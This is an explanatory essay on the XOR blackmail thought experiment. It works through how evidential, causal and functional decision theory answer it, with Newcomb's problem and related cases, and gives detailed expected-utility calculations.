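# XOR blackmail and the case for functional decision theory

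## The letter, the predictor and the three theories

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. A homeowner gets a letter from a stranger who never lies and who predicts other people's behaviour extremely well. The stranger would have sent it only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay the stranger $1,000 on reading it. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which in logic means one or the other but not both.) She has to decide whether to pay.

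The main contenders for a general rule of choice are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Supporters of a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT), use the letter as part of their argument for it. All three theories recommend the same act in most everyday decisions, so philosophers test them on cases like this one. The theories can recommend different acts when someone has already predicted what the agent will do and has acted on the prediction.

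### The scenario

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gave the story its standard form. Ben Levinstein is a philosopher. When they wrote the first version of the paper, Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group.

The agent in *Cheating Death in Damascus* has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. She does not know whether it is true, but a predictor does. (A predictor, in this literature, is someone who foretells what an agent would do in a given situation.) This one is greedy, accurate and well known for honesty. The predictor drafts a letter, claiming in it to know about the termites and to have sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these clauses is true:

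- (i) the rumour is false, and the agent is going to pay $1,000 upon receiving the letter;
- (ii) the rumour is true, and the agent will not pay upon receiving it.

Next the predictor works out what the agent would do if she received the letter. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one clause is true on that prediction. In the decision problem, the agent has received the letter and must choose what to do.

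The clauses can't both be true, since (i) requires a house without termites and (ii) requires one with them. They can both be false, in which case the predictor sends no letter. A small table can show the whole rule.

| | She would pay on reading the letter | She would refuse on reading the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Termites** | No letter | Letter arrives |
| **No termites** | Letter arrives | No letter |

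The columns sort people by what they would do, so someone who never gets a letter still belongs in one of them. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a published exchange with a sceptical correspondent, Soares points out that an accurate predictor leaves only two of the four combinations of letter and termites open to any one person. Someone who would pay either gets the letter and has no termites, or has termites and gets no letter. Someone who would refuse either gets the letter and has termites, or has neither.

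The published story does not give the prior, which is the probability of termites before the person knows whether a letter will come. If this is 10%, a person who would pay has a 90% chance of getting the letter, and a person who would refuse has a 10% chance.

A real homeowner would have good reason to doubt much of this, but the agent in the story does not. She knows how the rule works and how good the predictor is, and she is sure that the predictor follows the rule, so she need not wonder whether the same letter went to every house in the street. The only thing she doesn't know is whether her house has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory*, the longest early statement of FDT, why they give their imaginary agents accurate beliefs like these. An agent who mistakes chess for checkers may play badly, but that reveals little about how well she makes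 decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the predictor infallible only to simplify the exposition. In the exchange with the correspondent, Soares held that the problem still works at 99% accuracy, and probably even at 51%, so long as termites cost enough more than the payment. With a fallible predictor, the table holds for most people instead of all of them, and an honest sender will sometimes send a letter whose claim is false.

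### Where the case comes from, and its name

Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem as "Evidential Blackmail" in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). Their version has a stock-trading AI and a rumoured company scandal instead of the homeowner and termites of later versions. They wanted an exact account of what a good decision is, because they thought the designers of very capable AI systems would need one, and they built the case as a counterexample to EDT. Levinstein and Soares introduced the termites in the first version of their paper. MIRI announced that paper in *New paper* (2017), calling XOR blackmail a "new decision problem" on which EDT fails. Yudkowsky and Soares used the termite story the same year and credited it to Soares and Fallenstein.

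Critics of EDT already had a standard counterexample, the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In it, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. The agent must decide whether to smoke. Levinstein and Soares wanted a better example for two reasons. The smoking lesion problem makes sense only if the agent is, oddly, unsure about her own desires. It also invites the "tickle defence", the reply that an agent who has noticed her craving already has evidence of the lesion, so she learns nothing more about her health by smoking. Levinstein and Soares hold that this reply is unavailable in the case of the letter.

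The word "blackmail" is a poor fit, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, has objected to it. A blackmailer threatens to do something harmful unless the victim pays, but the sender of this letter threatens nothing. Whether the house had termites was settled before the predictor got involved. The predictor never adds or removes termites, and the $1,000 doesn't pay for an inspection or treatment. The word does capture how the letter feels to someone reading it, which is a lot like "pay me, or you have termites". Most writers have kept the name.

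### Expected utility

EDT, CDT and FDT are all versions of one idea, that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. In the letter case dollars do the job, so termites count as −1,000,000 and paying as −1,000. To find the expected utility of an act, list the outcomes it might lead to, multiply the utility of each by its probability if the agent does the act, and add up the results:

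EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, if act) × U(outcome)

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

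The student is tempted not to study because she would rather have had the fun whether she passes (5 beats 1) or fails (−2 beats −8). Decision theorists call an option *dominant* if it comes out ahead in every possible state of the world. Choosing the dominant option is normally sound advice, but it is wrong here because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

Nobody disputes the verdict on the student. EDT, CDT and FDT use the same formula, but they disagree about what "if act" means in it and about what it takes for one thing to depend on another.

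### Three ways to read "if"

A follower of **evidential decision theory** chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it. She weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so any correlation between the act and the world can affect her calculation, even if the act doesn't cause what it correlates with. Schwarz points out that one attraction of this approach is that it needs only probabilities and not the concept of causation, which philosophers have never defined to general satisfaction.

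Under **causal decision theory**, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. She may know that people who do a certain thing tend to be unlucky, but she ignores the correlation if doing it does not cause the bad luck. On this view, the aim of choosing is to bring about good outcomes rather than to receive good news.

**Functional decision theory** (FDT) starts from the rule an agent carries out when she decides, which leads from her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this rule as a mathematical function, her *decision function*. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision function that gives the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. This includes her own act and any accurate prediction of it, even one made years earlier.

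Yudkowsky and Soares explain the claim about predictions without backward causation, by comparing the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design and no signal passes between them, but if both work properly, both will show 7336. It would be strange to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stayed the same. In the same way, a good predictor has worked through the agent's decision function, or something close to it, and so reaches the answer she will reach. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that the act and the prediction both depend on the output of the same function.

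According to MIRI, FDT succeeds Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and generalises Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she had observed anything.

Levinstein and Soares object to both older theories, arguing that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to a decision and that CDT treats relevant correlations as spurious. Whether that is fair depends on which correlations are relevant, a question on which philosophers have been divided by a puzzle much older than the letter.

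### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if they predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing she does now will change what is in the box.

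A follower of EDT uses the predictor's 99% accuracy to conclude that the million is very probably in box B given that she takes only that box, and very probably not there given that she takes both. A follower of FDT gets the same probabilities by supposing that her decision function has one output or the other and letting the prediction vary with it. A follower of CDT holds the contents of the box fixed whichever act she considers. If *p* is the probability she gives to box B being full, the calculations are as follows.

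| | Only box B | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | Only box B |
| CDT | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Only box B |

Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 at one point in their evidential calculation; the correct figure is 0.99 times $1,000,000, or $990,000. The value of *p* does not affect the causal agent's choice, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty.

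Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight. Defenders of taking one box mostly appeal to the record. Nearly everyone who took only box B got a million, and nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. Defenders of taking both answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. They can also ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside box B. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes, and it seems perverse not to follow a well-informed friend's advice when the agent already knows what it would be.

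Yudkowsky and Soares reject the friend's reasoning, at least in cases involving predictors. Saying that the agent would have been $1,000 better off with both boxes means imagining that her act changes while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. They consider this the same mistake as imagining a working calculator that shows the wrong sum. A two-boxer will reply that the box is a physical object with its contents already inside, whatever function anyone has computed. I doubt that either side can settle the matter by appealing to Newcomb's problem alone.

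Intuitions about Newcomb's problem divide so sharply that Levinstein and Soares do not treat it as decisive. They look instead for cases where the right choice is clearer.

The puzzle also gives no reason to prefer EDT or FDT to the other, since both recommend leaving box A behind and earn the same amount. An evidential agent leaves it because taking only box B is a sign that box B is full, while a functional agent leaves it because the prediction depends on the output of her decision function. Without that dependence, she would take both boxes. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who goes by eye colour alone, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this also takes both, since no output of her decision function would have changed the prediction.

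The letter is a harder test of that difference because its sender controls much less than Newcomb's predictor. The predictor decides whether there is a million dollars in the box, while the sender decides only whether a letter arrives and doesn't control the million-dollar loss. What would followers of EDT, CDT and FDT each do after receiving the letter, and do their choices, or their reasons for them, favour FDT over its rivals?

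## Working out the evidential answer, and whether it can be defended

A follower of EDT pays the $1,000. Her reasoning uses the expected-utility formula, with a conditional probability in place of the loose phrase "if act". She conditions on the act she is considering and on whatever she has observed, which here is the arrival of the letter:

V(act) = Σ P(state | letter, act) × U(act, state)

The two states are termites and no termites. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. To judge an act, the agent considers only the possibilities in which the letter came and she performs that act, and calculates her expected utility across them.

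### The answer with a perfect predictor

If the predictor never errs, a homeowner who gets the letter and pays has no termites, and one who gets it and refuses has them.

V(pay) = 0 × (−$1,001,000) + 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = 1 × (−$1,000,000) + 0 × $0 = −$1,000,000

Paying comes out $999,000 better than refusing. The result is the same for any prior probability of termites other than 0 or 1. A homeowner who had thought the chance of termites was one in ten thousand before the letter arrived, an expected loss of only $100, would still pay $1,000.

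In the original version of the case, Soares and Fallenstein gave their stock-trading AI a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asked for $100 million. Before any message, the expected loss from the scandal was $600,000. An evidential agent that gets the message still pays the $100 million, because it calculates that it would certainly lose $150 million if it refused.

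The evidential answer does not rest on a false belief. A payer who gets the letter does have a sound house, and she is right to feel relieved. Her payment also makes the sender's statement true, as the wiki entry *termite dilemma* points out. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that some readers will be tempted to pay, and expresses hope that the temptation will fade after its explanation of the functional answer.

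### The answer with a predictor who makes mistakes

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability on new evidence, to check whether the evidential agent pays only because the predictor is perfect. Let *t* be the prior chance of termites and *q* the predictor's accuracy, the chance that it correctly predicts what a person would do on reading the letter. We assume that the predictor is right equally often about people with infested houses and people with sound ones. We also assume that payers and refusers are equally easy to predict, and equally likely to have termites before any letter comes.

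A payer can now get the letter in two ways. Her house may be sound and the predictor right about her, which has probability (1 − *t*)*q*, or her house may be infested and the predictor wrong, which has probability *t*(1 − *q*). Dividing the probability of the infested case by the total gives

P(termites | letter, pay) = *t*(1 − *q*) / [*t*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *t*)*q*]

For a refuser, the letter comes if her house is infested and the predictor is right, or if it is sound and the predictor is wrong:

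P(termites | letter, refuse) = *tq* / [*tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)]

If 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and each house has a 10% prior chance of infestation, then each group has 1,000 infested houses. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

| | Letters to infested houses | Letters to sound houses | Chance of termites, given a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |
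| Would refuse | 990 | 90 | 91.7% |

An evidential agent who pays therefore expects to lose $2,121, which is the $1,000 payment plus about 0.1% of $1,000,000. If she refuses, she expects to lose $916,667. She still pays, and would do so even if the predictor's accuracy were very low.

| Accuracy | Termites if she pays | Termites if she refuses | V(pay) | V(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 91.7% | −$2,121 | −$916,667 |
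| 90% | 1.2% | 50.0% | −$13,195 | −$500,000 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | −$97,457 | −$103,659 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | −$101,000 | −$100,000 |

At 50% accuracy the predictor is guessing at random, the letter carries no information, and she keeps her money. The payment is a thousandth of the damage, so paying is better news whenever her probability of termites is more than 0.001 lower if she pays than if she doesn't. When the accuracy *q* is close to 50%, the difference between these probabilities is about 8*t*(1 − *t*)(*q* − 0.5), which is 0.72(*q* − 0.5) when *t* is 10%. Setting this equal to 0.001 shows that she switches to paying at an accuracy of about 50.14%.

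The prior now matters, though not much. With a 1% chance of termites, she pays if the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time. In the stock-trading version, the predictor has to be much more accurate, right about 99.8% of the time, before the evidential agent pays, because the payment is two thirds of the loss and the scandal is unlikely to begin with. At 99%, refusing leaves a 28% chance of a scandal and an expected loss of about $43 million, so the agent keeps its $100 million. This is partly why the termite story is a better test of EDT.

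Suppose we relax the assumption about errors, so that the predictor is wrong about 1% of people overall but all its mistakes concern infested houses. A payer who receives a letter then has a 1.1% chance of termites instead of 0.1%, which is still low enough that she pays.

### Lewis's charge

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, a leading advocate of CDT, accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news" and said that it "commends the ostrich as rational". An agent who follows EDT cannot change the facts that worry her, so she picks the act that would give her the best news about them.

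A follower of EDT can fairly ask what is wrong with managing news in general. Someone who studies harder so as to hear that she has passed is managing the news too, and nobody objects, because studying brings about the pass. The objection must be to managing news about things the agent has no influence over. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, mark the place in the formula where this happens. They divide each state into upstream factors *K*, which the act does not influence, and downstream factors *C*, which it does. Evidential expected utility is then

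V(*A*) = Σ_K P(*K* | *A*) × Σ_C P(*C* | *K*, *A*) × U(*K*, *C*, *A*)

Only the first probability is disputed. Termites are causally prior to paying, but the evidential agent still weights them by their probability given that she pays. A causal agent uses the unconditional probability of *K*.

Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind, but Isaacs and Levinstein think he chose the wrong case. One-boxing doesn't show that someone is behaving like an ostrich, because followers of FDT also take one box, and they don't do it to get good news. The letter is a better example of ostrich-like behavior, since followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay and only followers of EDT want the reassurance. MIRI also presents the letter as a more exact test of where EDT fails.

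Evidentialists have been answering Lewis for decades, in large part by trying to show that a careful agent who follows EDT would not do the foolish things critics expect.

### The tickle defence

The best known of these answers was developed for the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get a fatal cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. In their simplest model, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The calculation is then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of taking only box B, so the evidential agent refrains. That looks silly, because she gives up a pleasure without improving her health.

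In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells replied that this calculation leaves out something the agent knows. A lesion has to make people smoke somehow, and the obvious way is by making them want to. An agent who notices the craving, or "tickle", has had her bad news before she decides anything. Among people with the same craving, those who light up are no more likely to have the lesion than those who hold back. Write *c* for the chance of cancer given her craving, and the sums become

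V(smoke) = (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

V(refrain) = (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000

She smokes, whatever *c* is. The craving *screens off* the act from the lesion, meaning that once she knows about the craving, the act is no further evidence of the lesion.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper 2020), a survey of decision puzzles that a very capable AI might get wrong, gives two conditions under which the defence fails. The agent may lack a good enough model of herself to notice the tickle, or she may regard herself as one of a class of agents who all decide in much the same way. Neither condition need hold for an ordinary smoker. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence works here, but also object that the problem is unfair to EDT. If the agent lived among other followers of EDT, none of them would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking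 and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers drop the case.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an evidential agent who receives the letter pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge. Suppose the homeowner has watched herself for years and is 99.9% sure that she will pay. With an infallible predictor, someone holding the letter has termites exactly when she is going to refuse, so her chance of termites is already down to 0.1%. But when she considers refusing, she looks only at the possibilities in which she refuses, and in every one of them the house is infested. Knowing her own inclination makes termites less likely by her estimate, but it doesn't weaken the link between refusing and termites, so she still pays.

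Casper illustrates the contrast by changing the smoking case. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she lacks it and will not. A craving can no longer screen off the act, because the predictor's statement is about the act itself.

The defence is stronger than its critics allow when the predictor is fallible. Suppose the sender relies on a questionnaire that the homeowner filled in last year, a method that is right about 99% of people, and that she has kept a copy and knows how the sender scores the answers. She can then work out what the sender predicted. If the sender predicted that she would pay, the letter means that her house is sound, and it will still be sound if she refuses. If the sender predicted that she would refuse, the letter means that she has termites, and paying will not help. Either way, her act tells her nothing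 more about the house, so a follower of EDT keeps her $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to swap in a fallible predictor. That is true for the arithmetic above, which uses only the predictor's accuracy, but the tickle defence depends on how the predictor achieves that accuracy. The defence works for the homeowner if the sender uses only what she can also see, but not if the sender has scanned her brain or followed her deliberation to its end, including everything she notices about herself on the way. The story doesn't specify which kind of predictor the sender is, though the second kind is closer to the intended one.

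An agent who can screen off the prediction in this way can do the same in Newcomb's problem, and will then take both boxes. Philosophers who like EDT because its followers get the million may not want to defend it this way. Others would welcome the agreement with CDT. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reports that critics had judged earlier attempts to reconcile the two theories to be failures, but that Huttegger has since developed a new one. It models deliberation as a process in which the agent learns about herself, but she must still learn, before she acts, whatever the predictor based the prediction on.

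### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic form, proposed a different repair. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is certain she will choose it, and Jeffrey suggested that a rational agent should choose only ratifiable acts. To apply the test, she supposes she has chosen an act and asks whether she would do better to perform a different one, perhaps through a slip of the hand.

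In the smoking lesion problem, smoking passes the test and refraining fails it, which is the sensible result. Suppose the agent has decided to refrain. She now thinks she probably lacks the lesion, and smoking by accident would not change that but would be worth an extra $1,000 to her. If she has instead decided to smoke, she already has the bad news about the lesion, and refraining would only lose her the $1,000.

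The ratifiability test makes matters worse for EDT when it is applied to the letter. Suppose the homeowner has received the letter and decided to pay. The predictor is infallible and foresees slips as well as decisions, so if she refused at the last second, it would have predicted that, and the letter would mean she had termites. Paying still looks best, so it passes the test. Now suppose she has decided to refuse. If she slipped and paid, the letter would mean the house was sound, which she would much prefer, so refusing fails. A rule that she may choose only ratifiable acts would therefore require her to pay.

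The result would be reversed if the predictor could foresee decisions but not slips in carrying them out. If the homeowner decided to pay, she would know that her house was sound and would be glad to keep the $1,000 by accident. If she decided to refuse, she would know that she had termites and would see no point in paying as well. Refusing would then be the only ratifiable act. But the sender's clauses are about whether she pays, not what she decides, so this argument for refusing works only if the predictor can't foresee slips, a limit the story doesn't mention.

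Isaacs and Levinstein worry more generally that in some problems no act is ratifiable. An agent who must choose only ratifiable acts then has no permissible option.

### Making payment impossible

An evidential agent will refuse to pay if she is certain beforehand that she won't pay. The denominator of P(termites | letter, pay) includes the probability of paying, so the expression is undefined when that probability is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the usual convention that EDT excludes any act with probability zero, so she refuses because it is the only act left.

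She must be exactly certain that she won't pay. If she gives paying even a one-in-a-billion chance, the cases in which she has the letter and pays are very unlikely, but with an infallible predictor her house is sound in all of them, so V(pay) is still −$1,000. She therefore pays, even though she was almost certain that she wouldn't.

This is hard to count as a defence of EDT, because somebody has to work out the right answer by other means and then plant it in the agent as a certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher James Joyce, who objects that a theory in need of this kind of help can't claim to be the correct theory of rational choice. The same trick can also produce the wrong answer. An agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that extreme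 priors can make an evidential agent do anything.

The problem also arises without odd priors. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform. An agent who knew the world that well would have no alternatives to compare. The standard remedy is to say that nobody is ever completely certain what she will do, because a stray cosmic ray might always hit her brain.

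### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares turned that remedy into a counterexample. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. She should obviously take the $100.

Suppose, though, that she is used to thinking of herself as someone who takes the $1. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, and she puts the chance of deliberately choosing the $100 at one in a billion, then a ray accounts for about 999 in 1,000 of the cases in which she ends up with the $100.

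V(take $100) ≈ $100 − 0.999 × $1,000 = −$899

V(take $1) ≈ $1

So she takes the $1. Her expectation was accurate, and acting on it keeps it accurate. Whenever she takes the $100, a ray has hit her, and she loses $900 overall.

An agent who starts with the opposite expectation does well. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $100, then taking the $1 would be a sign of a ray, so she avoids it. Either expectation confirms itself, and nothing in the EDT formula favours the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula takes the agent's beliefs as given, including those about her own acts, and does not specify where they should come from.

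An evidentialist can reply that the trap needs a very peculiar agent. With these numbers, she escapes if she thinks the chance that she will deliberately take the $100 is above about nine in a million, and it is fair to ask why anyone who understood the choice would be so sure of choosing badly. I think this reply answers the practical worry but not the theoretical one, because the agent's belief that she will choose badly is accurate and EDT gives her no reason to abandon it.

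According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the evidential agent goes wrong by using a conditional probability to answer a question about what would happen. If a sensible person took $1 when she could have had $100, she probably had a good reason, perhaps because a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. It doesn't follow that someone who sees no such stranger would profit by taking the $1. If you told a follower of CDT or FDT that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, she would take it and prove you wrong, whereas the evidential agent treats the correlation as fixed and chooses accordingly.

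One could keep EDT but explicitly exclude the misleading correlations. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for finding them, which holds fixed a feature that matters to the agent and correlates with her act but is causally independent of it. In the letter case that feature is the termites, and refusing is $1,000 better whether they are assumed present or absent. The test therefore shows that ordinary EDT is misleading her, so the modified theory assigns termites the same probability for both acts, and she refuses. But she now has to know what causes what before she can choose, a requirement EDT was supposed to avoid. She also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it is not obvious that the modified theory retains much of EDT.

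### A case without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein, the second of whom co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offer a case called Torture that needs no predictor. This matters because some evidentialists may feel that cases with infallible letter-writers and precisely aimed cosmic rays are too strange to teach us anything.

Kidnappers holding John toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds. In each round, a device shows a green light for heads or a red light for tails, and it is right 90% of the time. If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory of each round after it ends. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees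 a red light. He now sees a red light. Should he pay?

He plainly shouldn't pay, since the money buys only a broken light, but evidential reasoning favors paying. If John is someone who doesn't pay, neither light is rigged, and a red one means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red because he rigged it in the first. In that second round, he has seen either two red lights or a green one followed by a red one. If both were red, only the first is evidence, and the chance of torture is 90%. If the first was green, neither light was rigged, so they cancel out and the chance is 50%. John doesn't know which round he is in, so if he pays, his credence in torture falls somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. That is better news than 0.9, and it is worth a dollar to someone who cares far more about torture than about money.

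The argument depends on a view about self-locating belief, meaning belief about where or when one is. Some philosophers accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which says that only evidence about what the world is like should change one's confidence in claims about what the world is like. On that thesis, the only relevant evidence John gains when he sees red is that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves calculate that, whether or not John is a payer, the chance of seeing at least one red light is 0.59 and the chance of tails together with at least one red light is 0.495. His credence in torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, in both cases. Since paying would not lower that credence, a follower of EDT keeps the dollar.

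Isaacs and Levinstein think most specialists reject the thesis, but they also offer a variant that doesn't depend on it. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John can no longer have the same experience twice, and "I see a dim red light" becomes ordinary evidence about the world. His credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. The difference is small, but it outweighs a dollar for anyone who fears torture enough. For readers who think an agent with memory loss is not fully rational, they suggest replacing the second round with a twin who is sure to choose as John does.

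The improvement comes from the false alarms that payers add. In 100 kidnappings of men who don't pay, the kidnappers torture 50, and the men see an average of 100 red lights, 90 of them in cases that end in torture. In 100 kidnappings of men who pay, the kidnappers again torture 50, but the men see an average of 109 red lights, 94.5 of them in cases that end in torture. That lowers the share from 90% to 86.7%. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts migraines to send extra warnings at random, so that each warning will be less alarming.

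They consider Torture a stronger case against EDT than the letter, because John predicts only himself and tampers directly with the signal he is worried about. They also think the tickle defence fails against it, because the choice John actually makes is what matters. That is right if he is certain that his choices match. But if they match only because both come from an inclination he can feel, noticing the inclination would tell him what he does in the other round, and paying now would tell him nothing more. Torture shares this weakness with the letter, although it needs no exotic predictor.

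Followers of EDT sometimes have a better excuse for preferring ignorance. In another of Isaacs and Levinstein's examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $1 to stop the experimenters from showing her what is in the opaque box. A follower of EDT pays because she knows that if she saw the contents she would take both boxes, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Paying looks odd, but it protects her from a later choice that she now expects to regret. The only later choice John could be protecting himself from is another chance to waste a dollar.

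### What an evidentialist can still say

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who wrote a book defending EDT, had already disputed the word "ostrich" in 2021. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he distinguishes several possible meanings, some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. On his preferred definition, a theory is ostrich-like if it would have people tamper directly with their own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine.

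EDT doesn't recommend avoiding bad news. According to EDT, a patient who fears a biopsy result gains nothing by throwing the envelope away unopened, because doing so is no evidence that she is healthy. The homeowner who pays isn't deceiving herself either, since her payment is real evidence about her house and she believes exactly what that evidence supports. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill and don't want to argue over definitions. They object that John wastes his dollar because he values good news about something he can't affect.

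That leaves the option of accepting the verdict and paying the sender, which is easier to defend than it may sound. To judge how she will fare if she pays, the agent should consider the possibilities in which she pays, and given the letter, her house is free of termites in all of them. A critic who tells her to use some other probability of termites is asking her to act on a figure she wouldn't believe once she had chosen. She can add that among people who get the letter, payers lose far less than refusers. She may also agree that she would have done better if, before any letter came, she had adopted a policy of refusing, but say that it is too late for that now.

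Evidentialists have long relied on results of this sort in Newcomb's problem, where people who follow their advice end up rich. But Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Weatherson also warns against reading much into such comparisons, since for almost any two theories someone can construct a case that favours either.

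Torture raises a more specific problem for an evidentialist who accepts the verdict on the letter. She says that paying is right because payers do better *per letter*. John could equally say that payers do better *per red light*, but in his case paying clearly just produces more red lights. Paying has a similar effect for the homeowners. In the count of 20,000 people above, payers and refusers each have 1,000 infested houses. The payers' letters are more reassuring because the sender writes to 8,910 payers with sound houses and only 90 refusers with sound houses. If diluting the bad news is a poor reason for John to pay a dollar, the evidentialist needs to explain why it is a good reason for the homeowner to pay a thousand.

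## Working out the causal answer, and the versions that pay

An agent who follows standard CDT refuses to pay. She agrees with the evidential agent that payers who get the letter have termite-free houses, but she refuses because paying the $1,000 would not affect whether her own house has termites. Agents who follow some variants of CDT do pay. These variants differ from the standard theory over what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise.

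### The graph and the intervention

Where the evidential formula has a conditional probability, the causal formula has the probability of each state under an intervention:

U(act) = Σ P(state | do(ACT = act), letter) × U(act, state)

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(ACT = pay) means setting the act to "pay" in a model of the situation and changing only what is causally downstream of it. The agent therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects.

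The graph in *Cheating Death in Damascus* starts from two facts: whether termites have infested the house and whether the agent is predisposed to pay. Arrows run from both to the predictor, who either sends the letter or doesn't, and another arrow runs from the predictor to the agent's act of paying or refusing. The act and the infestation determine how much she loses. No arrow runs from the act to the letter or the infestation.

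The graph also shows how refusing can be such strong evidence of termites without causing them. Suppose a lamp lights only when exactly one of two switches is up. If the lamp is on and the left switch is up, the right one must be down, although neither switch moves the other. The letter is like the lamp, because termites and a disposition to pay are unrelated in the general population and become correlated only among people who have received it.

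An evidential agent uses that correlation. A causal agent who considers do(ACT = pay) cuts the act loose from its usual causes, so she does not reason backwards from paying to her predisposition, and from there to the state of her house. If *p* is the probability she gives to termites now that the letter has come, it is the same *p* for both acts:

U(pay) = *p* × (−$1,001,000) + (1 − *p*) × (−$1,000) = −$1,000,000*p* − $1,000

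U(refuse) = *p* × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − *p*) × $0 = −$1,000,000*p*

Paying is $1,000 worse whatever *p* is. It is also $1,000 worse in each state taken separately, so refusing is the dominant act. Unlike the student deciding whether to study, the homeowner can rely on dominance if causal influence is the only kind of dependence that matters, which is the point an evidentialist disputes. (If a blackmailer threatened to release the termites himself, paying would change what happened, and a follower of standard CDT would pay.)

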